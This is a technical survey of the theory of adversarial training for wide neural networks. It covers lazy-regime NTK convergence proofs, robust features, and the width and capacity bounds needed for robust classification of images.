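# Lazy-Regime and Feature-Learning Analyses of Adversarial Training

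## Adversarial training and the two regimes of learning in wide networks

Adversarial training is a method of making neural networks harder to fool. An image classifier will often change its answer when someone alters the image too slightly for a person to notice. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. At every step of adversarial training, an attack searches for small changes to the training inputs that raise the current network's loss (a measure of how wrong its outputs are), and the training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on those altered inputs. The method works, but imperfectly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used it to train networks that kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 46% on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) against the strongest attacks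 they tried.

To explain why adversarial training works, theorists have used two different accounts of how training changes a network. In the first, the network is so wide that each weight barely has to move, and training only changes how much the network uses the quantities that its random starting weights already compute. In the second, the hidden weights move substantially, and the quantities themselves change.

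### The min-max objective

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) give convenient definitions in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. A network with weights $W$ outputs $f(W,x)$ on input $x$, and $\ell$ is the loss. The perturbation set $\mathcal{B}(x)$ contains every input that the attacker may substitute for $x$, such as all inputs within a distance $\delta$ of it. For images, the attacker may usually change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, common values of $\varepsilon$ are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues require that the perturbation sets of two training examples overlap only if the examples share a label, since otherwise no classifier could be correct on both sets.

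An attack is a function $\mathcal{A}(W,x)$ that picks one point from $\mathcal{B}(x)$, and its choice may depend on the current weights. Two losses follow:

$$L_{\mathcal{A}}(W)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f(W,\mathcal{A}(W,x_i)),y_i\big),\qquad L_*(W)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{x'\in\mathcal{B}(x_i)}\ell\big(f(W,x'),y_i\big).$$

The left one is the surrogate loss $L_{\mathcal{A}}$, the loss on the inputs that this particular attack produces. The right one is the robust loss $L_*$, the highest loss that any attack could cause. Adversarial training aims at $\min_W L_*(W)$, a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations, but it can compute only $L_{\mathcal{A}}$, which never exceeds $L_*$ and can be much smaller. For example, if the attack leaves every input unchanged, the surrogate loss is the ordinary training loss. A low surrogate loss is therefore good evidence of robustness only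 when the attack is strong.

The standard attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, $x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x \ell)$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. Finding the true maximum of the loss over this set is hard in general, but when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images per dataset, the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They note that gradient methods could still miss isolated points with much higher loss.

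The weight update uses the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ at the perturbed inputs. It treats these inputs as fixed data, although the attack would have produced different ones for a different $W$.

### Expanding the network around its starting weights

Most of the theory concerns a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units:

$$f(W,x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x).$$

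Each unit has a weight vector $w_r$ with $d$ entries, which start as independent standard Gaussian draws. The activation function $\sigma$ is nonlinear, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\sigma(z)=\max(z,0)$. The output signs $a_r=\pm1$ stay fixed during training. Gao and colleagues also start the units in pairs with equal weights and opposite output signs, so the network outputs exactly zero before training. This antisymmetric initialization is mostly a convenience.

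Now let each weight vector move by a small amount $\Delta_r$ from its starting value $w_r^0$. To first order,

$$f(W,x)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma'(w_r^0\cdot x)\;x\cdot\Delta_r .$$

This is linear in the weight changes but not in $x$, since the functions $a_r\sigma'(w_r^0\cdot x)\,x/\sqrt m$ can depend on the input in quite complicated ways. The random draw fixes these functions before training begins, and training sets only their coefficients $\Delta_r$.

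A small $\Delta_r$ can be enough for learning because the effects of many small shifts add up. For example, in a network with $m=10{,}000$ units and MNIST inputs of $d=784$ pixels scaled to length 1, each starting weight vector has norm about $\sqrt{784}=28$. If every weight vector shifts by 0.01 in the direction $a_r x$, a unit with slope 1 contributes $0.01\times0.01=0.0001$ to the change in output, where one factor is the shift and the other is $1/\sqrt m$. Ten thousand such contributions add up to 1, the size of a label. With ReLU, about half the units are switched off for any given input, so the total is nearer 0.5. The shifts have to be coordinated, because with random signs they would mostly cancel and the output would move by about 0.01.

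The comparison with 28 makes the approximation look slightly better than it is, because the activation acts on $w_r\cdot x$, whose typical size is 1. Still, a change of 0.01 is small compared with 1. If $C$ bounds the second derivative of $\sigma$, the error of the linear formula is at most $\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_r \frac C2 (x\cdot\Delta_r)^2=0.005\,C$, compared with a linear effect of 1. ReLU has no second derivative at zero, but fewer than 1% of the units start close enough to the kink to cross it. More generally, let $R$ be the root of the summed squared shifts (here $R=1$). The linear term can be as large as $R$ when the slopes of $\sigma$ are at most 1, while the error is at most $CR^2/(2\sqrt m)$, so at fixed $R$, wider networks are closer to linear.

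These bounds are the same for every unit-length input $x$, so the network stays nearly linear in its weights at the perturbed inputs used in adversarial training as well as at the clean ones.

### The neural tangent kernel and its function space

Training by small gradient steps on a network that is linear in its weights is equivalent to a kernel method, that is, a method which predicts at a new input by comparing it with the training inputs. The comparison function here is the inner product of the network's weight gradients at two inputs:

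$$K_W(x,x')=\nabla_W f(W,x)\cdot\nabla_W f(W,x')=\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m \sigma'(w_r\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_r\cdot x')\;x\cdot x'.$$

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced it and gave it the name, usually shortened to NTK. At random initialization this is an average over many independent units, so as $m$ grows it settles on its expected value. For ReLU the limit has a closed form, $K(x,x')=x\cdot x'\,(\pi-\varphi)/(2\pi)$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the inputs. (Training the output weights too would add a second term.)

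The kernel appears as soon as one asks how the output at some input $x$ changes while the weights follow the gradient. Let $\tilde x_i=\mathcal{A}(W_t,x_i)$ be the perturbed version of example $i$ at time $t$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}f(W_t,x)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n K_{W_t}(x,\tilde x_i)\;\ell'\big(f(W_t,\tilde x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss in the output. Each perturbed example pulls the prediction at $x$ with a force proportional to its kernel similarity with $x$. So far this is exact for any network. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinite width the kernel does not change during training, in networks of any depth, over a fixed stretch of time. For finite networks, Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Kernels, Data & Physics*, give a bound on the drift of order $1/\sqrt m$, provided among other things that the kernel matrix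 on the training data is invertible. In ordinary training with squared loss, the final predictor is then a formula one can write down, $K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}Y$, with $X$ the training inputs and $Y$ their labels.

Those theorems assume a fixed training set, so they do not automatically apply to adversarial training, which keeps changing its inputs. But the equation does show that if the kernel is constant, an attack can change only the points at which the training algorithm evaluates it.

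The functions that such a kernel model can represent form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). A function's RKHS norm measures its size, and here it equals the smallest total weight change $\big(\sum_r\|\Delta_r\|^2\big)^{1/2}$ that makes the linear formula equal to the function. At infinite width the functions take the form $f(x)=\mathbb{E}_w[\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x\cdot v(w)]$, and the norm is the smallest possible value of $(\mathbb{E}\|v(w)\|^2)^{1/2}$. A finite network approximates such a function by moving unit $r$ by $a_r v(w_r)/\sqrt m$. The total movement hardly depends on the width, so each unit moves less as units are added.

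Fitting the labels exactly requires a norm of at least $\sqrt{Y^\top K(X,X)^{-1}Y}$. This quantity also appears in bounds on the error on new data, as *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) recounts.

For robustness the norm matters because it limits how fast a function can change:

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\|f\|\,\sqrt{K(x,x)+K(x',x')-2K(x,x')}.$$

Take the ReLU kernel and two unit-length inputs 0.5 radians apart, with labels $+1$ and $-1$. The square root comes to 0.51, so a function that fits both labels needs a norm of at least $2/0.51\approx3.9$. Now let an attacker rotate each input by up to 0.2 radians. The function must equal $+1$ and $-1$ at points only 0.1 radians apart, the square root drops to 0.19, and the norm must be at least 10.4. Robust fitting asks for more movement than ordinary fitting, and the demand rises steeply as the perturbation sets approach each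 other. (These are lower bounds from two points; a real dataset can ask for far more.)

### What makes training lazy

It is tempting to conclude that width is what keeps the weights near their starting values. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that the real cause is scale. They call training lazy when a model follows the same path as its linear approximation until training stops, and for squared loss they derive a sufficient condition:

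$$\kappa=\|h(w_0)-y^*\|\;\frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2}\ll1 .$$

Here $h(w_0)$ is the model's initial output and $y^*$ is the target output. $Dh$ measures how strongly the output responds to changes in the weights, and $D^2h$ measures how quickly that response changes. When $\kappa$ is small, the output can reach the target before the response changes much. Multiplying the output by a large constant $\alpha$ makes $\kappa$ fall like $1/\alpha$, as long as the initial output stays bounded, which the antisymmetric initialization ensures by making it zero. This scaling makes almost any smooth model lazy, even if it isn't wide.

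The effect of width depends on the factor in front of the sum. For a two-layer network with prefactor $\alpha(m)$ and zero-mean random units, Chizat and colleagues bound the expected $\kappa$, up to constants, by $m^{-1/2}+(m\,\alpha(m))^{-1}$. With $\alpha(m)=1/\sqrt m$, both terms vanish as the network widens. With $\alpha(m)=1/m$, the second term stays at 1, so the bound no longer guarantees lazy training. In the example with 10,000 units, the prefactor $1/m$ would turn a shift of 0.01 per unit into an output change of 0.01 rather than 1. For the output to reach a label, every unit would have to shift by about 1, the typical size of $w_r\cdot x$, and the linear formula is no longer reliable for shifts that large.

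In this second situation, called feature learning, the hidden weights change substantially, the kernel changes with them, and the network learns to compute functions of the input that it did not compute at the start. The name "feature learning" can mislead, because the hidden layers of a lazy network train too. Jacot and colleagues remark that each hidden activation changes less as width grows, while the collective change remains significant. However, the representation in a lazy network does not really change.

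Lazy training clearly reduced ordinary accuracy in the experiments of Chizat and colleagues. They trained widened versions of two standard image networks on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with an output scale of $10^7$ to force laziness. Test accuracy fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for VGG-11 and from 91.0% to 56.7% for a ResNet. Part of the drop comes from bad numerical conditioning rather than laziness itself, since the lazy networks could not even fit their training data, and the paper cites a specially designed linearized network that reached 77.4%. The results give a reason to doubt that successful networks are lazy, but the experiments measured only clean accuracy, so they leave open how a lazy network performs under attack.

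### Robust and non-robust features

Comparing the two regimes on robustness requires a definition of a robust feature. The usual one comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which defines a feature as any function $\phi$ from inputs to real numbers, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Labels are $y=\pm1$.

- A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if $\mathbb{E}[y\,\phi(x)]\ge\rho$, so that it correlates with the label.
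- A useful feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if $\mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{x'\in\mathcal{B}(x)}y\,\phi(x')\big]\ge\gamma$, so that the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation.
- A useful, non-robust feature is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ bounded away from zero but not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma\ge0$.

An example that Cagnetta and colleagues take from earlier work by Tsipras and co-authors illustrates the definitions. One coordinate, $x_0$, equals the label with probability 0.9 and its opposite otherwise. Each of $d$ further coordinates is Gaussian with mean $10y/\sqrt d$ and variance 1. With $d=10{,}000$ that mean is only 0.1 in magnitude, so each of these coordinates alone barely predicts the label, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time. If an attacker can shift every coordinate by up to $20/\sqrt d=0.2$, the normalized average's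 correlation with the label falls from 0.995 to $-0.995$, while that of $x_0$ falls only from 0.8 to 0.6. The average is the better feature on clean data, but $x_0$ is the robust one, and nothing in ordinary training favors $x_0$.

Ilyas and colleagues argued that real images contain both robust and non-robust features. In one experiment, they perturbed training images until a standard network misclassified them, relabeled them with the predicted class, and trained a new network on the result. Every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network did well on the original test set, so the perturbations must have carried information that generalizes. In another experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network responds to in its last hidden layer. Standard training on these images produced a classifier with good robust accuracy.

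The account has limits, some of them acknowledged in the original work. Under the formal definitions, a useful robust feature combined with a useless fragile one can count as useful and non-robust, which is not the intended meaning. Some adversarial examples also don't exploit useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that come from blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful, arguing that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. The definitions remain convenient however that dispute is resolved. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, for instance, Tsilivis and Kempe keep the scheme for problems with many classes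 but replace correlation with accuracy.

In the framework of Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier is a weighted sum of features, $\mathrm{sgn}\big(b+\sum_\phi c_\phi\,\phi(x)\big)$. A lazy network has this form with fixed features, so adversarial training can only adjust the coefficients. That is enough in the Gaussian example, because $x_0$ is one of the features and a classifier that puts all its weight there keeps 90% accuracy under attack. Images may be harder, because the robust features in the experiment with rebuilt images came from the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network, whereas a lazy network's features are fixed at random initialization. Researchers have proved that adversarial training converges in the lazy regime. Outside that regime, the hidden weights can change in response to the attack. It remains open whether reweighting random features can give robustness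 at an RKHS norm that a network of feasible width can reach, or whether the features themselves have to change.

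## Why adversarial training converges when features stay fixed

Mądry and colleagues observed that adversarial training reliably brings wide networks to a low loss on their perturbed training inputs. The reason is not obvious, because the loss is not convex in the weights and the attack changes the training inputs at every step, so a step that helps against one set of perturbations might not help against the next. For networks in the lazy regime, Gao and colleagues proved that gradient descent does almost as well as the most robust network within a small distance of initialization, and that some network within that distance is robust if the width is large enough. The result about gradient descent is very general, but the existence result requires far more width and, in its general form, assumes that the kernel's function space contains a robust classifier.

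### The convergence theorems

The theorem for deep networks covers $H$ trained layers of $m$ ReLU units each, between a first layer and an output layer that are random and fixed. All inputs, including perturbed ones, must have length 1. The loss must be convex and smooth in the network's output and have bounded slope, as the usual cross-entropy loss does.

Let $B(R)$ be the set of weights in which every trained layer lies within $R/\sqrt m$ of its starting value. (A layer's starting weights have total norm about $\sqrt{2m}$, so this is a very small neighbourhood.) Let $W_*$ be the weights in $B(R)$ with the lowest robust loss. After each gradient step, the algorithm projects the weights back onto $B(R)$ if they have left it. Theorem 4.1 then states that for a tolerance $\tau$ and a width of at least order

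$$m\;\ge\;\max\Big(\frac{R^9H^{16}}{\tau^7},\;d^2\Big),$$

with a step size of order $\tau/(mH^2)$, about $R^2H^2/\tau^2$ steps are enough to ensure, with high probability over the random start, that

$$\min_{t}\,L_{\mathcal A}(W_t)\;\le\;L_*(W_*)+\tau .$$

Theorem 5.1 gives the same conclusion for one hidden layer with a smooth activation and antisymmetric initialization. Here $R$ bounds the total movement of all the weights, as in the earlier discussion of the linear approximation. The width $m$ need only be of order $R^4/\tau^2$, and the algorithm is gradient descent without a projection. With a step size $\eta$ of order $\tau$, it runs for about $\sqrt m/\eta$ steps, which is of order $R^2/\tau^2$ at the smallest allowed width.

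The left side of the inequality uses the surrogate loss, which depends on the attack used in training, while the right side uses the robust loss of the best network in the ball, which does not depend on that attack. The theorem also concerns the best step of the run rather than the last one. This matters little in practice, since anyone running the algorithm can record the surrogate loss at each step and keep the weights that gave the lowest value.

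More importantly, neither theorem guarantees that $L_*(W_*)$ is small. If the most robust network in the ball has a robust loss of 0.5, a tolerance of 0.1 guarantees only that the surrogate loss falls to 0.6 or lower. Increasing $R$ adds networks to the ball, so it can lower $L_*(W_*)$ and cannot raise it, but the required width grows as $R^4$ for one hidden layer and as $R^9$ for deep networks.

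### Treating the attack as an opponent in online learning

Convergence proofs for ordinary training of wide networks typically show that the network's weight gradients at the $n$ training inputs stay linearly independent, so each gradient step removes a fixed fraction of the loss. This argument fails for adversarial training because the inputs keep changing and the attack may be any function of the weights. For example, a tiny change in the weights can make PGD reach a different local maximum, where the loss has a different value. The surrogate loss then jumps as a function of the weights and has no gradient at the jump.

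Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by borrowing from online learning, which studies a repeated game. In each round a learner picks a point, an opponent who may have seen that point picks a loss function, and the learner incurs the loss at its point. If the loss functions are convex, gradient descent guarantees that the learner's average loss is not much higher than that of the best single point in hindsight, however the opponent plays. In adversarial training, the learner's point is the weights $W_t$, and the opponent's loss function is the average loss on the perturbed inputs $\tilde x_i=\mathcal A(W_t,x_i)$. These inputs are held fixed for that round, as they are in the weight update.

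The proof tracks the squared distance from the current weights to $W_*$. Let $g_t$ be the gradient at step $t$. One gradient step changes the distance by

$$\|W_{t+1}-W_*\|^2=\|W_t-W_*\|^2-2\eta\,g_t\cdot(W_t-W_*)+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2 .$$

Suppose for a moment that the network is exactly linear in its weights. The loss on fixed inputs is then convex in the weights, so it lies above its tangent plane at $W_t$, and

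$$g_t\cdot(W_t-W_*)\;\ge\;L_{\mathcal A}(W_t)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\big(f(W_*,\tilde x_i),y_i\big)\;\ge\;L_{\mathcal A}(W_t)-L_*(W_*).$$

The important step is the second inequality. The attack computed $\tilde x_i$ to increase the loss of $W_t$, not $W_*$. Since $\tilde x_i$ lies in the perturbation set, the loss of $W_*$ at $\tilde x_i$ is at most its worst-case loss over that set, and the average of these worst-case losses is $L_*(W_*)$. The proof uses only the fact that $\tilde x_i$ lies in the perturbation set, so it covers FGSM, PGD, a random perturbation or no perturbation.

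Now add up the distance formula over $T$ steps. The intermediate distances cancel, the first is at most $R$, and the last is not negative. If $G$ bounds the length of the gradients,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\big(L_{\mathcal A}(W_t)-L_*(W_*)\big)\;\le\;\frac{R^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

With $\eta=\tau/G^2$ and $T=R^2G^2/\tau^2$, each term on the right equals $\tau/2$, so the average gap, and therefore the smallest gap, is at most $\tau$. For one hidden layer with slopes of at most 1, $G$ is about 1, so $R=1$ and $\tau=0.1$ give about 100 steps.

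A real network is only nearly linear. For one hidden layer with a smooth activation, the loss on a fixed input can fall below its tangent plane by at most order $\|W_t-W_*\|^2/\sqrt m$. As long as the weights stay within a few multiples of $R$ of their initial values, this adds an error of order $R^2/\sqrt m$ to the average gap. The error drops below $\tau$ once $m$ is of order $R^4/\tau^2$, which is the width in Theorem 5.1.

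Nothing forces the weights to stay in the ball of radius $3R$, so the proof bounds how far they can move while the surrogate loss exceeds $L_*(W_*)$ by more than the tolerance. During this time, each step would bring the weights closer to $W_*$ if the network were exactly linear. The nonlinearity can undo this, but over the whole run it can multiply the squared distance to $W_*$ by at most about $e\approx2.7$. Weights that start within $R$ of $W_*$ and leave the ball must end up at least $2R$ from $W_*$, so their squared distance must grow by a factor of at least 4. So if the weights ever leave the ball, the surrogate loss must already have come within the tolerance at some earlier step, which is all the theorem claims.

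The near-linearity is harder to establish in deep ReLU networks because it has to hold at every input the attack might choose, not only at $n$ known points. Gao and colleagues notice that moving the input from $x$ to $x'$ has the same effect on all later layers as a small change in the first trained layer. This lets them reuse existing results about small weight changes at a fixed input. They then cover the sphere with a fine grid of inputs, apply the result around each grid point, and check that the total probability of failure stays small.

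### The deep-network bound in numbers

Theorem 4.1 hides its constants. Setting them all to 1, with $R=1$, three trained layers and a tolerance of 0.1, gives a width of

$$\frac{3^{16}}{0.1^{7}}\approx4\times10^{14}$$

units per layer. Each trained layer would then hold almost $2\times10^{29}$ weights. The number of steps, by contrast, is $3^2/0.1^2=900$, which is quite ordinary.

The step count is small because the width cancels. Wider networks have larger gradients in this parametrization, with $G^2$ of order $mH^2$, but the ball has radius $R/\sqrt m$ and shrinks to match. The width has to be so large because of the kinks in ReLU. The proof bounds the error from nonlinearity by

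$$m^{-1/6}\,R^{4/3}H^{5/2}\sqrt{\log m},$$

so halving the error takes about 64 times the width. Solving for $m$ gives roughly $R^8H^{15}/\tau^6$, and the theorem raises each exponent by one, apparently to absorb the logarithm. With a smooth activation and one hidden layer, the same $R$ and $\tau$ lead to a width of only 100.

A width of $4\times10^{14}$ is sufficient for the proof, but adversarial training may not need it. The proof bounds every error by its worst case and doesn't use any structure in the data. Gao and colleagues note that greater depth can only hurt their bound, although practitioners use deep networks for good reason. The theorem establishes that the attack's ability to react to the weights doesn't prevent convergence, and that the required width is polynomial in the depth and the input dimension once $R$ is fixed. Networks of practical size are far too narrow for the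 theorem to cover, so it doesn't establish that they converge for this reason.

$R=1$ is also optimistic. In the earlier example of two inputs half a radian apart, fitting the labels took a norm of at least 3.9, or at least 10.4 under an attack of 0.2 radians. That example used ReLU, so putting these norms into the bound for smooth activations gives only a rough idea of the scale. For those two data points, the width rises from about 23,000 without the attack to about 1.2 million with it, a factor of 50.

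### Whether the kernel's functions include a robust classifier

To show that $L_*(W_*)$ is small, one needs a robust network inside the ball. Gao and colleagues look for it in the RKHS of the tangent kernel, the space of functions that an infinitely wide lazy network can represent. Their Assumption 5.2 states that for any tolerance $\tau$ this space contains a function $f$ with

$$|f(x_i')-y_i|\le\tau\qquad\text{for every training example } i \text{ and every } x_i'\in\mathcal B(x_i).$$

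The assumption follows if the kernel is universal, meaning that its functions can approximate any continuous function on the input set arbitrarily closely. Perturbation sets with different labels do not overlap, so some continuous function equals the right label on each of them, and a universal kernel can approximate it. But universality depends on the activation function and the inputs. The kernel of the quadratic ReLU, $\sigma(z)=\max(z,0)^2$, contains only even functions, which take the same value at $x$ and $-x$. Gao and colleagues therefore require that no perturbation set overlap the mirror image of one with a different label. They note that appending a constant coordinate to every input ensures this.

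The next step approximates the function with a finite network. Each function in the RKHS is an average over random weight vectors $w$, and its norm measures the typical length of the coefficients $v(w)$ in that average. A finite network has only $m$ random weight vectors, so its linear part replaces the average with a sample mean. For this step, Gao and colleagues need a bound $b$ on the length of every $v(w)$, and they show that functions with a finite $b$ come arbitrarily close to every function in the RKHS.

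The approximation error has to be small everywhere on the sphere at once, because an attacker will look for inputs where the approximation is bad. An ordinary sampling argument would show only that the sample mean is accurate at most inputs. Gao and colleagues prove that the largest sampling error is of order $b\sqrt{d/m}$, where the factor $\sqrt d$ comes from covering all inputs. Each unit moves by at most $b/(2\sqrt m)$, so the total movement is at most $R=b/2$. The difference between the real network and its linear part adds an error of order $b^2/\sqrt m$. Both errors vanish as the network widens, so Theorem 5.2 gives a robust network in $B(R)$ at a width of order $R^4/\tau^2$, the same as in the convergence theorem. Together, the two theorems show that adversarial training reaches a surrogate loss of about $\tau$.

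This looks like a modest requirement until one asks how large $R$ is. It depends on the data, the perturbation sets and the tolerance, and Theorem 5.2 gives no formula for it. For the quadratic ReLU, where Gao and colleagues work out the dependence on $\tau$ without Assumption 5.2, the required width is of order

$$\frac{1}{\tau^{d+1}}\log\frac1\tau ,$$

multiplied by a constant that depends on the data and the perturbation sets. For MNIST, with $d=784$ and $\tau=0.1$, the first factor alone is $10^{785}$.

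The exponent comes from the need to rule out narrow spikes in the error. The available approximation theorem controls the average squared error over the sphere. If the error exceeds $\tau$ at one point and the functions involved are not too steep, it stays of order $\tau$ on a patch of radius proportional to $\tau$. The sphere has $d-1$ dimensions, so the patch has a volume of order $\tau^{d-1}$ and contributes about $\tau^2\cdot\tau^{d-1}=\tau^{d+1}$ to the average. Ruling out such a patch therefore requires an average squared error below this amount.

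The RKHS also becomes restrictive in high dimension. Gao and colleagues place a robust classifier in it using a result that requires bounded derivatives up to order $(d+3)/2$, which is 394 for MNIST. They describe their approximation results as qualitative guidance only, and say they expect the radius needed in practice to be smaller than the theorem requires.

### How separated data remove the exponential dependence on dimension

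The exponential width comes from a method that works for any dataset with compatible labels. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, assumed more about the data and constructed a robust classifier explicitly. Let $s$ be the smallest distance between any two training inputs and $\delta$ the attack radius. The training set is $\gamma$-separable if

$$\gamma\le s\,(s-2\delta).$$

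This is stricter than Gao and colleagues' condition because it also applies to pairs of examples with the same label. It is still fairly plausible for images. Zhang and colleagues examined a random sample of 500 CIFAR-10 training images and found that the images were not too close to their nearest neighbours, except perhaps for a very small fraction.

Their classifier gives each training example its own detector:

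$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,q(x_i\cdot x),$$

where $q$ is a polynomial in one variable that approximates a step from 0 to 1. Take a perturbed version $\tilde x_j$ of example $j$. It lies within $\delta$ of $x_j$, and for inputs of length 1 this means $x_j\cdot\tilde x_j\ge1-\delta^2/2$. It is at least $s-\delta$ away from every other training input, so $x_i\cdot\tilde x_j\le1-(s-\delta)^2/2$. If $q$ is close to 1 in the upper range and close to 0 in the lower one, only the detector for example $j$ responds, and the output is close to $y_j$.

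Between the two ranges is a gap in which $q$ may take any value. Its width is

$$\tfrac12\big[(s-\delta)^2-\delta^2\big]=\tfrac12\,s\,(s-2\delta)\ge\tfrac\gamma2,$$

which explains the definition of $\gamma$. A polynomial needs a high degree to climb steeply, and here a degree of

$$D=\frac{24}{\gamma}\ln\frac{48n}{\tau}$$

is enough to keep the combined error of all $n$ detectors below $\tau/3$. A known lower bound on the degree nearly matches this, so a cleverer choice of polynomial would not help much.

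The difficult part does not depend on the dimension because each detector depends on $x$ only through the inner product $x_i\cdot x$. The complexity of representing a polynomial of this inner product with random ReLU features depends on the polynomial's degree and coefficients, not on the dimension. The coefficients may grow exponentially with the degree $D$, up to about $2^{6D}/\gamma$, but $D$ is only logarithmic in $n/\tau$, so this growth is a power of $n/\tau$. The final width is polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\tau)^{1/\gamma}$.

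Zhang and colleagues also had to show that the real network stays close to its linear approximation at all inputs simultaneously. Earlier proofs bounded the probability of failure at a single input. Covering the sphere takes a grid of about $e^{d\log m}$ points, and summing those earlier bounds over the grid would again have required exponential width. In the scaling that Zhang and colleagues use, each unit moves by at most $R/m^{2/3}$, so only about $Rm^{5/6}$ of the $m$ units can switch on or off at a given input. They show that the probability of a larger error at that input is at most about $e^{-m^{1/3}}$. The sum of these probabilities over the grid is small once $m$ is of order $d^3$, up to logarithmic factors.

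The training analysis uses the same online-learning argument as before, but for ordinary ReLU and without a projection. Each gradient step is so small that no unit moves further than order $R^2/(\tau m^{2/3})$ over all $T$ steps. To keep this movement within the range where the linear approximation holds, $m$ must be at least of order $(R^2/\tau)^{24}$. Other parts of the proof require $m$ to be at least of order $n^8$, which is about $4\times10^{37}$ for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

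Constructing the robust classifier requires an even wider network. In the setting of Zhang and colleagues, random points lie about 1.22 apart, which gives $\gamma\approx1.4$ for an attack radius of 1/20. With 50,000 examples and $\tau=0.1$, the polynomial in the construction has a degree of almost 300, and the bound on its coefficients is about $10^{535}$. The width in the proof grows at least as fast as the square of that bound. The result therefore improves on the exponential one in how the required width scales with dimension, but it does not bring the theory closer to the size of real networks.

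The required width is exponential in $1/\gamma$, and $\gamma$ falls to zero as the attack radius approaches half the distance between the closest examples. Even without an attack, $\gamma$ is at most $s^2$, so closely spaced data still lead to an exponential width, although polynomial width is enough for ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this as a gap in their construction. The mismatch suggests that at least part of the exponential requirement comes from the proof and not from robustness.

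### How much capacity robust fitting requires

Some of the extra size is unavoidable, at least in the worst case. Gao and colleagues measure capacity by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. An interpolation class can fit any labels on any $n$ points that are more than $2\delta$ apart. A robust interpolation class can do so while keeping each label constant on the ball of radius $\delta$ around its point. Some four-layer networks with order $n$ parameters can interpolate any $n$ points, and their VC dimension is at most of order $n\log n$. Any robust interpolation class must have a VC dimension of at least order $nd$.

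The proof of the lower bound uses $n/2$ tiny clusters placed far apart, each consisting of $d$ points shifted slightly from a common centre along the $d$ coordinate directions. For any labelling of a cluster, a hyperplane separates the positive points from the negative ones. A ball of radius $\delta$ is so much larger than the cluster that its surface is almost flat there, so one ball can cover all the positive points and another all the negative points, with the hyperplane running between them. The $n/2$ clusters therefore need $n$ balls. A robust interpolation class can assign any labels to $n$ separate balls, so it can also produce any labelling of the $nd/2$ points inside them.

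For a dataset the size of MNIST, with 60,000 examples and 784 pixels per image, $nd/2$ is about 24 million, while $n\log n$ is about 660,000, ignoring constant factors. Gao and colleagues connect this to Mądry and colleagues' finding that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean inputs. The connection is loose because the theorem applies to function classes that can fit every possible labelling of every well-separated dataset, and real images with their real labels may be much easier to fit.

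The bound also depends on the size of the attack. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, measure this size by the ratio $\lambda$ between the attack radius and half the smallest distance between examples with different labels. At $\lambda=1$, the attack balls around the closest such examples touch. They point out that the VC bound of order $nd$ was known only for sufficiently large ratios. When $\lambda$ is below $1/(5n\sqrt d)$, robust fitting takes order $\sqrt n$ parameters, ignoring logarithms, which is no more than ordinary fitting. For the dimensions of MNIST, that threshold is about $10^{-7}$, so robust fitting needs no extra parameters only when the attack is far too weak to matter.

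For larger attacks, Kim and colleagues prove that some datasets require at least $\lambda^2\min(n-1,d)$ units in the first hidden layer, and that order $nd^2\lambda^4$ parameters are always enough, again ignoring logarithms. With MNIST's dimensions and $\lambda=0.5$, these bounds give a minimum of 196 units and a sufficient size of about $2\times10^9$ parameters, which is twenty orders of magnitude below the $2\times10^{29}$ weights per layer in the lazy convergence bound. The comparison is rough, since both figures drop constants, and Kim and colleagues choose the weights by hand instead of finding them by training. Still, it indicates that the enormous widths in the lazy theory come mostly from requiring the robust network to lie close to a random initialization and from loose estimates in the proofs, rather than from robust fitting itself.

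### What the guarantee covers

The theorems guarantee a low surrogate loss, which is the loss on the training examples against the attack used in training. They hold for weak attacks as well as strong ones, so a network with a low surrogate loss may still fail against a stronger attack. Gao and colleagues list as an open question whether the guarantee extends to other attacks. They also mention the alternative of training on an upper bound of the robust loss, computed by a verification method. A low value of this bound certifies robustness on the training examples.

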